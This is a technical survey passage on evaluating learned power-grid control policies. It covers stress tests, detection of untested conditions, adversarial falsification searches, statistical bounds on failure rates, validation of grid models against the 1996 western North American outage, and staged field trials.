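*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups its tests by what changes physically. Besides routine operation, the categories are demand, renewable output, network limits, data-centre cooling and workload, and backup generation. None of these tests changes the grid's connections, so passing them all is no evidence that a policy can handle unfamiliar topologies.

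In the transmission task, a policy decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run on a 118-bus grid and how much each should produce. It trained on British data from April to December 2025, and the routine test used data from January to March 2026. The stress tests either raised demand by 15 percent or cut line ratings by 15 percent, which is roughly the cut the earlier formula gives at 39 °C. The table shows the percentage of steps with an overloaded line, across five training runs with 50 test days each.

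| Method | Routine cost per day | Routine | Higher demand | Lower ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded for low cost only | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| Learned, with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 16.8% | 33.7% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

Keeping every generator on, which requires no learning, caused fewer overloads in every test than the learned policy with penalties. That policy looks safe when compared only with the other learned policy. Its advantage over keeping every generator on is a routine cost about a fifth lower, and an operator would have to decide whether that saving justifies three times as many overloads when ratings fall. No method avoided overloads completely. Pan and colleagues also applied the two stresses separately, whereas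 a heatwave brings both.

On their 141-bus distribution feeder, voltages stayed within limits in routine operation even without control, so a learned policy's perfect record there doesn't show that the policy works. One stress test doubled the solar capacity, but voltage never rose above its nominal value, so the test did not challenge the upper limit. The policies differed clearly only when the researchers narrowed the permitted voltage band. Violations then occurred in 8.7 of the 48 daily steps without control and in 4.9 with the best learned policies.

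The published results for the restoration policy compare two learned models, so they don't show how much of the 68 percent of demand would have stayed supplied without any switching.

### Recognising an untested case during operation

Li and colleagues consider it an open question which measures best show that a model is working outside its training data. Some simple checks are still possible. A program can check whether the current topology is on the list of tested ones, and whether loads, generation, air temperature and wind speed are within the tested ranges. This needs no machine learning, and the lookup can mistake an unlisted topology for a listed one only if the switch data are wrong.

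Separate ranges miss unusual combinations. Suppose two towns' loads normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One load is now 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other 1.5 below. Each is within its range, but the combination is very unusual. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the tested states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together. The distance is 6.7 in the example, but it would be only 1.5 if both loads were 1.5 standard deviations above average. The averages and correlations change with the topology, so each tested topology needs its own $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

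The developer can also train several networks from different random starting weights and have the program raise an alarm when they choose different actions. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. After each action, the program can compare the measured flows with the simulator's predictions. A persistent difference suggests that the grid model is out of date, perhaps because it lacks a new line.

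The held-out topologies and weather events can also be used to test the alarm. The developer should report how often the alarm sounds on ordinary days and, more importantly, what share of the policy's failures it flags beforehand. Because a state can be unfamiliar but harmless, or familiar but dangerous, the alarm can't replace the N-1 check on each action.

When the alarm sounds, control should pass from the policy to its fallback. If the policy gives topology advice, the dispatcher may work without it. For an emergency controller, the program has to assess the grid's state continuously and switch to the fallback before a fault occurs. Storms will set off many of these alarms, often when dispatchers are busiest, so the developer should test the fallback and the handover in the same weather cases as the policy.

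## Searching for the scenarios that break the policy

A developer chooses the contingency list and the weather cases before running the policy. In falsification, an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new case, so the search moves towards the cases that this policy handles worst.

### Failure as an optimization problem

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, define falsification as minimizing a "robustness value", which is positive when a system meets its specification and negative when it doesn't. For the emergency-rating condition in the earlier topology requirement, this value is the smallest margin on any line at any step:

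$$m(w) = \min_{t,\,\ell}\ \big(1 - \rho^{\mathrm{em}}_\ell(s_t)\big), \qquad \text{find } w \in W \text{ such that } m(w) < 0.$$

Here $w$ is a sequence of load changes, outages and measurement errors, and $W$ contains every sequence that counts as plausible.

In the five-line example, after the policy has opened the weak line, the search can cut one more strong line and vary the transfer. At 600 MW, the two remaining lines carry 300 MW each against emergency ratings of 320 MW, so the margin is 0.06. At 620 MW, it is 0.03. Because the margin shrinks as the transfer rises, the search tries higher transfers and finds a violation above 640 MW. The worst-case violation defined earlier is zero at both 600 and 620 MW, so it would not indicate which way to change the transfer.

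Margins for different limits need a common scale. If voltage must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, its margin is never above 0.1, while a lightly loaded line can have a margin of 0.8. A search that minimizes the smaller of the two margins would therefore focus almost entirely on voltage. Dividing each margin by its usual size corrects this.

Every evaluation of $m$ requires a full simulation of the closed loop. To save runs, Kötz and colleagues train an approximate model of the system and search on that. They then run each candidate failure on the original system. If the original system doesn't fail, they add the run to the training data and search again. A developer who searches with DC power flow should likewise rerun every failure with AC power flow.

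### Changing the grid or changing the measurements

A search can vary the grid's loads, generation and lines in service, or it can change only the measurements that the policy reads. False measurements affect the grid only when the policy acts on them.

The two kinds of failure need different comparisons. A "do nothing" policy ignores measurements, so false readings can't affect it. To find out whether false readings caused a failure, the developer repeats the same day with correct readings. If the grid survives, the policy's response to the false readings caused the failure.

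When the search changes the grid, the earlier comparison with "do nothing" shows whether the policy caused the failure. If "do nothing" also fails, a slow offline search over actions may still find a response that would have saved the grid, in which case the policy missed a remedy.

### The plausibility budget

The set $W$ limits the disturbances the search can use, and it largely determines whether a failure matters. Without this limit, the search would disconnect every line.

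*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the budget that RTE set for the opponent in a Grid2Op competition. The opponent could disconnect one line at a time, for four hours, at most once a day, and only from a set of ten lines that also underwent maintenance. A policy that fails under this budget has a serious problem, because losing a single line is an ordinary event. But a policy's success under this budget is little evidence that it would survive a storm that takes out three lines in an afternoon.

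The limit on how large a disturbance the search can apply should come from records of outages and meter errors, and the operator should agree to it before the search starts. It also helps to report the smallest disturbance that makes the policy fail. If a policy first fails when readings are wrong by 9 percent, an operator can compare that figure with the accuracy of its own meters.

### Four ways to search

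Random sampling requires no knowledge of the policy, but it rarely produces extreme scenarios. If a program draws each of a grid's 11 loads independently and uniformly from its range, the chance that all 11 fall in the top tenth is one in 100 billion. Weighting the draw helps somewhat. For example, RTE's opponent was more likely to cut a line when its loading was high relative to its own average.

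Gradient search changes the inputs in the direction that does most harm according to some objective $J$. The single-step version makes one change of the maximum permitted size. The multi-step version takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and returns to the permitted range after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x^{(k)}))\big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves any input that has left its range back to the edge. If the developer can't calculate the gradient, a program can estimate it by nudging each input up and down, which takes 400 evaluations per step for 200 inputs. Gradients suit measurements and loads, which vary continuously, but they don't apply directly to outages, because a line is either in service or not.

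A trained adversary is a second learned policy that earns more reward when the grid policy earns less. It can learn which outages to cause and when, but training it takes many simulated episodes. Bilevel optimization places one optimization problem inside another, which is useful when someone will respond to the policy's action.

### Worst-case load shedding by a line-switching network

Chevalier and colleagues used bilevel optimization in their 2025 study of networks that switch lines off to prevent wildfires. The switching problem that these networks imitate is to maximize

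$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\text{load served}}{\text{total load}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\text{fire risk of lines left on}}{\text{total fire risk}},$$

where the operator chooses the weight $\alpha$. Solving this problem on a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, which is the reason for training a network.

The verification problem has an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the network's inputs: loads within 25 percent of their base values, and line risks and $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The network turns these inputs into switching decisions, and the defender, representing the control room, responds with a redispatch:

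$$\max_{\text{loads, risks, }\alpha}\ \ \min_{\text{redispatch}}\ \ \text{load shed}.$$

A maximum over a minimum is hard to compute, so the researchers first replaced the AC power-flow equations with a convex relaxation, a looser set of constraints that every true AC solution also meets. The defender's minimization can then be replaced with its dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. This turns the two nested problems into a single maximization, which an ordinary local solver can work on using the network's derivatives. Each run took between 1 and 31 seconds.

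The result is a lower bound on the worst case for two reasons. The relaxation lets the defender use some redispatches that the real grid would not allow, so the calculated load shed can only be too low. The solver also finds only a local maximum, so a worse combination of inputs may exist.

The network outputs a probability for each line, and the search treats the lines as partly closed. For each grid, the table gives the range of results across four networks of different sizes, after the rounding and AC redispatch described earlier.

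| Grid | Load shed from optimization | Worst of 100 random samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.35 to 2.97 | 1.72 to 2.05 | 1.15 to 1.56 |
| 24 buses | 18.97 to 20.79 | 5.78 to 7.30 | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| 118 buses | 28.18 to 39.13 | 23.07 to 28.88 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

The paper gives no unit for these amounts. If the unit is the customary 100 MW, the highest figure for the 118-bus grid is 3,913 MW, about three quarters of the largest load the attacker could choose.

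Not all of that is due to the network, because the attacker also sets $\alpha$, which the operator would choose in practice. A high $\alpha$ means accepting more load shedding in return for less fire risk. The study doesn't report how much load the optimal switching would have shed for the same inputs. An operator would need that comparison, preferably with $\alpha$ fixed at the value it intends to use.

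Rounding changed some results a lot. For the smallest network on the 118-bus grid, the load shed rose from 10.45 with partly closed lines to 28.18 when each line was rounded to open or closed. The search therefore used a rather different system from the one that would be deployed, and searching with the rounded decisions might find worse cases.

On the 14-bus grid with the largest neural network, the optimization raised most real loads to their upper limits and lowered most reactive loads to their lower limits. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive load leads the neural network to switch off more lines, while high real load leaves more load to shed. Uniform sampling almost never produces this combination, so adding a few such cases to the random samples would make a fairer baseline.

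The abstract refers to models with more than 10 million parameters, but the paper's table lists 4,370 for the smallest and 9.64 million for the largest. The table appears to be right, because a network with 423 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,048 units and 186 outputs has 9.64 million weights and biases. The difference doesn't affect the results.

*Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the least load that an operator would have to shed for a given topology, which speeds up the search for the worst topology. According to the paper, a grid that splits into islands needs a model with a separate power balance for each island. This also applies to any search over line outages, since the worst cases often split the grid.

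### Opponents that disconnect lines

Trained adversaries first exposed how fragile competition-winning topology agents were. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked the KAIST and PARL agents, which had each won a Grid2Op competition in 2020. Their adversary could cut one line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, out of 864 in three days.

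| Opponent | KAIST, 14 buses | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, weighted by loading | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Random cuts were enough to show that the KAIST agent was unsafe on the larger grid, and training an adversary added little. The trained adversary made a much larger difference against PARL.

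An adversary trained against one agent also worked against others. The one trained against the KAIST agent cut the survival time of another competitor, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98, while one trained against a weak agent cut it only to 409. A developer can therefore start with adversaries from earlier projects, provided they were trained against strong policies.

Pan and colleagues then continued training the KAIST agent with each opponent present and tested it against all of them on the larger grid. The figures are again the number of steps survived.

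| Opponent in training | Tested with none | Random | Weighted random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the trained adversary improved results in every column, including the one with no opponent. This suggests that a better policy could have survived many of the original attacks, so the grid's limits did not cause all of those failures. Still, 333 steps is less than 28 hours. The adversary in the last column was fixed before the agent improved, so this test doesn't show how the agent would fare against a new one.

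To test whether this kind of training produces N-1 security, Omnes and colleagues took agents from two competitions, one with an opponent and one without, and simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines at every step of 24 test weeks. Their score puts 95 percent of the weight on the worst fifth of the lines, in this case two. A single line whose loss would cause an overload therefore lowers the score by about 78 percent of the maximum.

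rl_agnet, an agent from the competition with an opponent, had the highest N-1 score in almost every week, and its grid was less likely than a simple baseline's to overload after the loss of any of the ten lines. Two other agents from that competition did about as well as the baseline, although one of them had scored 52 in the competition, compared with the baseline's 11. The researchers think these two relied on correcting problems after a line was lost. The N-1 score measures only preparation, because the agent has no chance to respond.

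The comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training itself because it includes only one strong agent from the competition without an opponent, and the agents differ in other ways too. The N-1 score also covers only ten of the grid's 59 lines. Researchers still use opponents. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes one in its 118-bus test but not in its 36-substation test.

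### Agents that perturb the measurements

Tjhay and colleagues compared three agents that change the readings a topology agent receives from the 14-bus grid, but not the grid itself. The random perturbation agent imitates faulty equipment by setting a reading to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The gradient agent changes readings by up to 10 percent at every step to lower the score of the topology agent's preferred action. The third agent is trained by reinforcement learning to choose when to act and which change to make.

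Total reward and survival mostly stayed above 90 percent of their normal values under the gradient agent, and under the random agent at all but its highest rate. Both fell below 30 percent under the trained agent. Robustness scores measure such losses and how much the policy's actions change, while resilience scores measure how long performance takes to fall and recover.

| Score | Random, new fault in 20% of steps | Random, new fault in every step | Gradient | Trained |
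|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of the changed action to the original (1 = identical) | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps from start of drop to lowest reward | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps from lowest to highest reward afterwards | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Steps for the grid's state to recover | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

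The trained agent changed only about 5 percent of actions, yet the grid failed far sooner, so the number of changed actions is a poor measure of the harm they do. The resilience scores can also mislead, because the trained agent caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, which would look reassuring without the survival figure. Among these scores, only the slow recovery of the grid's state suggests the damage.

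The gradient agent's result also doesn't show that the policy tolerates 10 percent errors. That agent only makes the preferred action less attractive, without searching for a harmful replacement, so the policy often switches to a similar action. The trained agent does search for harmful actions, but under looser limits, because it can also replace readings with zero or a very large number. The published scores don't separate the effects of these cruder changes, some of which a simple range check might catch, from those of changes within 10 percent.

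In voltage control, too, the search should maximize voltage violations directly rather than the loss of reward. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested a learned policy on a 123-bus feeder over 50 simulated days. The policy had 650 voltage violations with correct readings, 3,000 under a single-step gradient attack and 5,437 under a multi-step one. But its reward fell further under the single-step attack, so a developer who ranked the attacks by reward would have picked the one that caused fewer violations.

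The tests allowed every voltage reading to be wrong by up to 0.1 of nominal, the full width of the permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05. Failures under errors that large are a reason to check the readings before they reach the policy, but they don't show that ordinary meter errors are dangerous.

### Diagnosing, retraining and retesting

A failing case often contains disturbances that have nothing to do with the failure. The developer can remove disturbances one at a time, rerunning the case each time, until only those needed for the failure remain. If two outages and one false reading are enough to cause the failure, the developer can much more easily tell whether the fault lies in the network, its threshold rule, the action filter or the simulator.

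If the network is at fault, the developer can add the cases where it failed to the training data. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained their security classifiers on data that included misclassified points from a systematic search. Stiasny and colleagues describe a loop that finds regions with little training data, solves a worst-case problem inside each region, and adds the resulting points to the training data. Retraining can break cases that used to work, so the developer should rerun every old failure and the full contingency suite afterwards.

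When a repaired policy passes the scenarios that used to break it, this shows only that the repair worked on those scenarios. The clearest evidence comes from Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a Go program with superhuman average play through nine rounds of repair. In each round, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired program. The final program could beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new adversary, using less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the program. It won 81 percent of its games against the final program by using a variant of the weakness that the nine rounds were meant to remove.

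The same testing error can occur with a grid policy, even though weather doesn't search for a policy's weaknesses as a Go adversary does. In the Go case, a developer who tested only against the earlier adversaries after nine rounds would have reported a nearly perfect result.

The idea that training with an adversary gives broad robustness goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which reported that it helped simulated robots cope with conditions that differed from training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) found a less consistent benefit. Simulated robots trained against one adversary performed well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries at once coped with both kinds. For a one-legged robot on unfamiliar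 test tasks, the average reward was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Randomly varying the robot's mass and friction during training did slightly better, at 1,636, although on another robot it did worse than no special training.

Chung and Zhang's results fit this pattern. A policy trained on single-step attacks had no violations under those attacks but 257 under multi-step ones, while a policy trained on multi-step attacks had none under either. Both attacks use gradients, change the same voltage readings and have the same budget, and the test included no missing data, outages or newly trained adversary. The grid evidence therefore supports the claim that training against a strong adversary can protect a policy from weaker disturbances of the same kind, which is narrower than the improvement in "general robustness" that Chung and Zhang describe.

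The developer should therefore keep at least one search method out of training and train a new adversary from scratch against each repaired version of the policy. Each search should get at least as much computing time as the one that found the original failure, since a shorter search may find nothing only because it stopped too soon. If the new adversary finds a failure, that case can be used in the next round of training, but the retrained policy then needs to be tested against another new adversary.

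## From simulator to real grid: sample size, model error and trial running

After searching for failures, the developer still has to estimate how often the policy will fail in service. To do so, they freeze the policy, draw scenarios at random from the conditions it will face, and count the failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

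$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 156,000 | 0.0019% | 0.0019% |

The first two rows match the sizes of published tests. Omnes and colleagues used 24 test scenarios, each a week long. An agent that completed all of them could still fail in 11.7 percent of weeks, or about six weeks a year. Pan and colleagues used ten three-day scenarios, and the PARL agent completed them all when it had no opponent. That result is compatible with failure in 26 percent of three-day periods.

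An operator might want fewer than one failure in 1,000 years. That is about 52,000 weeks, so the developer needs about 156,000 week-long runs without a failure, or 3,000 simulated years. If each five-minute step takes a hundredth of a second to compute, one processor can finish the runs in 36 days. Finding 3,000 years of realistic and varied weather and load is much harder.

If one run fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need about 247,000 runs. When many runs fail, the failure rate is easy to estimate. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a topology agent on one scenario and tested it on 1,000 simulated weeks on a 14-bus grid. The agent completed 965 weeks, so it failed in about one week in 29, and the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate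 is 4.6 percent of weeks.

These bounds assume that the developer tests one version once. If 20 versions each fail in 11.7 percent of weeks, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one completes 24 weeks without a failure. A developer who reports only that version has shown almost nothing about its failure rate. Each new version, including a repaired one, therefore needs to be tested on new scenarios.

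### Runs that share weather or load

Runs with the same load profile are not independent. Omnes and colleagues found that the agents' N-1 scores tended to fall when load was high, so two runs with the same load will tend to be in danger at the same hours.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 runs by combining 50 weather weeks with 20 random sets of outages each. If $m$ is the number of runs per week and $r$ is the correlation between their outcomes, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

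$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 3.1 percent. If no run failed, the developer can't estimate $r$ from failures, but can get some idea of it from how the line-loading margins vary. The cautious choice is to count each weather week as a single run, and fifty weeks without a failure then give an upper bound of 5.8 percent.

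In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a voltage-control agent on a model of the grid operated by ISO New England, where some of them work. The agent corrected the voltage violations in all 5,000 tests, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.06 percent. But the tests used only ten new contingencies. Even if the researchers had drawn those at random, ten successes could not rule out failure on up to 26 percent of contingencies. They selected the ten for variety and difficulty, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for contingencies in general.

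Cases that an adversary chooses have the same limitation. If a policy survives 500 of them, the developer can't claim a failure rate below 3/500, and if it fails all 500, it won't necessarily fail every day. To calculate a failure rate, the developer has to know how likely each case is in service and how likely the test program was to choose it.

### Reaching rare events

Importance sampling uses exactly those two probabilities. The test program draws severe cases more often than they occur and then reduces their weight in the average. If $f(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$ and $g(x)$ is the probability with which the program draws it, the estimated failure rate is

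$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

In an invented example, the policy fails only if two particular lines are lost in the same week. Each line has a one in 1,000 chance of failing that week, independently of the other, so the true rate is one in a million weeks. Ordinary sampling would take a million runs on average to produce one such week. If the program instead gives each line a 50 percent chance of failing, about 250 of 1,000 runs contain both losses. Each of those runs has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four millionths. The estimate is then close to one in a million, with a standard error of about 5.5 percent.

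The method can also give an estimate that looks reliable but is wrong. Suppose the policy also fails after the loss of a third line, which has a one in 10,000 chance each week, and the developer left that chance unchanged. The true failure rate is then about 100 times higher. But the chance that any of the 1,000 runs includes the third line's loss is only about 10 percent, so the estimate will probably still be one in a million. The developer can use the searches described earlier to find which cases to draw more often.

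When failures develop gradually, the program can split the runs instead. It saves the state whenever the highest line loading passes, say, 95 percent, and starts many new runs from that state with different random events. If one week in 100 reaches that loading and one in 100 of the new runs fails, the failure rate is about one in 10,000 weeks.

### Errors that more runs can't remove

All these rates describe the simulated grid. If the simulator is wrong, extra runs only make the wrong answer more precise.

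Because DC power flow ignores voltage changes and reactive power, it can understate a line's loading. If the actual voltage is 5 percent below nominal and reactive power raises the current by another 5 percent, a line simulated at 92 percent of its limit is really at about 102 percent.

Even an AC power-flow simulator omits the seconds between one steady state and the next, when generators can lose synchronism and relays can trip, correctly or not. Load models also matter during those seconds. When the voltage drops, a heater draws less power, which relieves the grid, but a motor draws about the same power by taking more current. A simulator that models motors as heaters will make the grid look more stable than it is.

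### The outage of August 1996

Planning models failed to reproduce the disturbance of 10 August 1996, which split the grid of western North America into four islands and affected 7.49 million customers. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes a reconstruction of the event done at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

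A 500 kV line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and flashed over. About five minutes later, two parallel lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary power station began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between regions. The swings grew, and the lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the first generator tripped.

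The engineers entered the recorded conditions and the same sequence of events into a simulation with the standard planning data. In the simulation, the swings died away and the voltage held. The drop in frequency was only 60 percent of the recorded one. To match the recordings, the engineers had to:

- add a detailed model of the direct-current link to southern California and its controls
- add the automatic control that raised output at three large hydro plants
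- stop large steam plants from responding at once to the fall in frequency
- represent how power stations on the lower Columbia river really controlled voltage
- replace part of the simplified load with motors, because people were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps

After the first four changes, the simulated swings still died away more readily than the real ones. The table compares the final model with the recordings. Negative damping means the swings grow.

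| Stage | Recorded | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After the hydro plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

A policy trained on the original data would have learned to run a grid that steadied itself, and a million test runs without a failure would not have exposed the mistake. Measurement delay also matters. At the frequencies in the table, each swing lasted about four seconds, so a controller acting on readings two seconds old would push in the wrong direction and strengthen the swings it was supposed to damp.

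The corrected model fits the event well, but the engineers made five kinds of change to achieve that fit. Predicting a second event without further changes would be stronger evidence for the model. Kosterev and colleagues say that utilities adopted the changes on an interim basis.

### How engineers validate a grid model

Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, describe the usual procedure for validating a grid model. Engineers choose a recorded disturbance, build a power-flow case for the moments just before it, simulate the disturbance and compare the result with the recording. They have to repeat this periodically because new generators and loads make the model less accurate. Errors that seem insignificant on their own can also add up.

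Engineers can test individual power plants too. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the 1996 outage led the western reliability council to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

A developer should ask which of an operator's models the tests used. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that control rooms and planners use separately developed models, which can give conflicting results, as the analysis of a 2011 outage in Arizona and southern California showed. The state estimator is another source of error because it inserts small fictitious loads around the grid to make the measurements and the model agree. Together, these loads can change the solution significantly.

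The developer can also test whether the policy tolerates errors in the model. Shi and colleagues trained voltage agents on 14-bus and 200-bus grids with wrong line impedances, in one case with random errors of up to 20 percent on every line, and tested them with the correct values. The agents still corrected voltages almost as well as those trained on the exact model, though the errors had some effect on power losses. The "real" grid in the test was the same simulator with the correct impedances, so Shi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the agents are suitable for real grids. The 1996 planning data had wrong numbers but also lacked whole control systems, and varying the impedances doesn't test for such omissions.

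### Steps towards the live grid

The developer can now bring the policy closer to the real grid in stages, each exposing errors that the previous one could not.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator, with AC power flow, relays and dynamics | Actions that work only in the training simulator | Errors that both simulators share | The simulators disagree about whether an action is safe and nobody can explain why |
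| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost messages, commands with the wrong sign or scale | Errors in the simulated grid | A late command breaks a limit, or the fallback doesn't take over |
| Shadow running | Bad live data, unlisted topologies, an excessive number of proposed actions | How the real grid would respond | A proposal that passed the action filter fails a separate N-1 check |
| Advice to an operator | Whether dispatchers understand and use the proposals | How the policy would behave without them | Dispatchers accept bad proposals or ignore most good ones |
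| Limited action | The real grid's response to small actions | Its response to large actions and rare faults | The policy breaks a limit, or the response differs from the prediction by more than an agreed amount |

The second simulator should come from a different team if possible, and use different software. Comparing the two simulators will not reveal errors in load data that both use.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time and exchanges signals with the physical controller and relays. This test matters most for an emergency controller, because a delay of a few tenths of a second can determine the outcome. If the policy gives topology advice, the developer can connect it to a copy of the control-room software instead.

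Shadow running means feeding the policy live data and recording its proposed actions without carrying them out. If the policy proposes an action to relieve an overload at 10:00, the overload may still be there at 10:05, and the policy will propose the same action again. The record therefore doesn't show how the policy would continue after its own actions took effect. The developer can partly make up for this by copying the live state into a simulator, applying the action there and letting the policy continue.

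The 3/n rule also shows how slowly evidence accumulates in real time. After $T$ years without a failure, the operator can rule out only rates above $3/T$ a year, so one year without a failure is still compatible with a true rate of three a year. Evidence accumulates even more slowly for an emergency controller, because a year may pass without a single severe fault.

The advice stage will probably be slow, since a new control-room tool can take many years to go from testing to use, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues. They say dispatchers may switch off an inaccurate tool because of its false alarms, or come to trust it and then take an unnecessary and costly action on its advice. To detect misplaced trust, a trial can ask dispatchers to write down their own choice before they see the policy's. An emergency controller has to skip the advice stage.

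A trial that gives the policy limited control should start with one small zone and a range of commands so narrow that none can break a grid limit. Once the operator widens the range, the earlier record without violations no longer bounds the policy's failure rate.

### Trials so far

Published trials have used real operating data and at least one control room, but the ones described here report no results from a learned policy carrying out its actions on a live transmission grid. (Control rooms already use learned models that predict stability, which is a different task.)

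The trial in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closest. Diao, Shi and colleagues installed an agent in the provincial control centre in November 2019, as they report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020). Every five minutes, the agent read the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang (45 substations and about 100 lines) and proposed voltage settings for 12 generators in five power plants. It was meant to reduce transmission losses while keeping voltages and line flows within limits.

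Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The agent gave valid settings for 99.41 percent of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6 percent. Voltage violations were present in 1,019 snapshots, and the agent removed them completely in all but five.

These are good results for a first trial, but they are weak evidence about future reliability:

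- The remaining 0.59 percent is about 43 snapshots, or one a day. Most of these probably involved a missed target for losses or line flows, since only five snapshots still had voltage violations.
- Readings every five minutes for 42 days would give 12,096 snapshots, and the paper doesn't account for the missing 40 percent. The team trained on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation had converged, so the missing ones may include difficult cases.
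- The team made extra copies of the data, shuffled them and set aside 20 percent for testing. If the pool held three copies of each snapshot, about 96 percent of the test snapshots also appeared in training.
- The team updated the agent twice a week, so the record covers about a dozen versions.

State Grid's Jiangsu company paid for the work, and some of its employees were among the researchers. Diao and colleagues mention a separate pilot, then under way, in which an agent would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone without waiting for approval. This is a sensible form of limited action, but they had no results yet.

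Other Chinese tests took place offline. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) worked with State Grid's Zhejiang company on agents that adjust line flows in planning cases, where engineers have time to check the results. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operating data from the East China Grid to test agents that change generator outputs after a disturbance. Three of these agents corrected every frequency problem, so they would have met a requirement that covered only frequency, but they left 68, 86 and 16 cases with overloaded lines.

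The main American project, HADREC, developed an emergency controller with federal funding between August 2019 and November 2022. Its final report is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023). The utility PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots from its control-room system. The team tested a hybrid of learned and rule-based control on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid with 110 base cases, then on a 20,000-bus model of a real grid. It also connected the learned controller to commercial control-room software.

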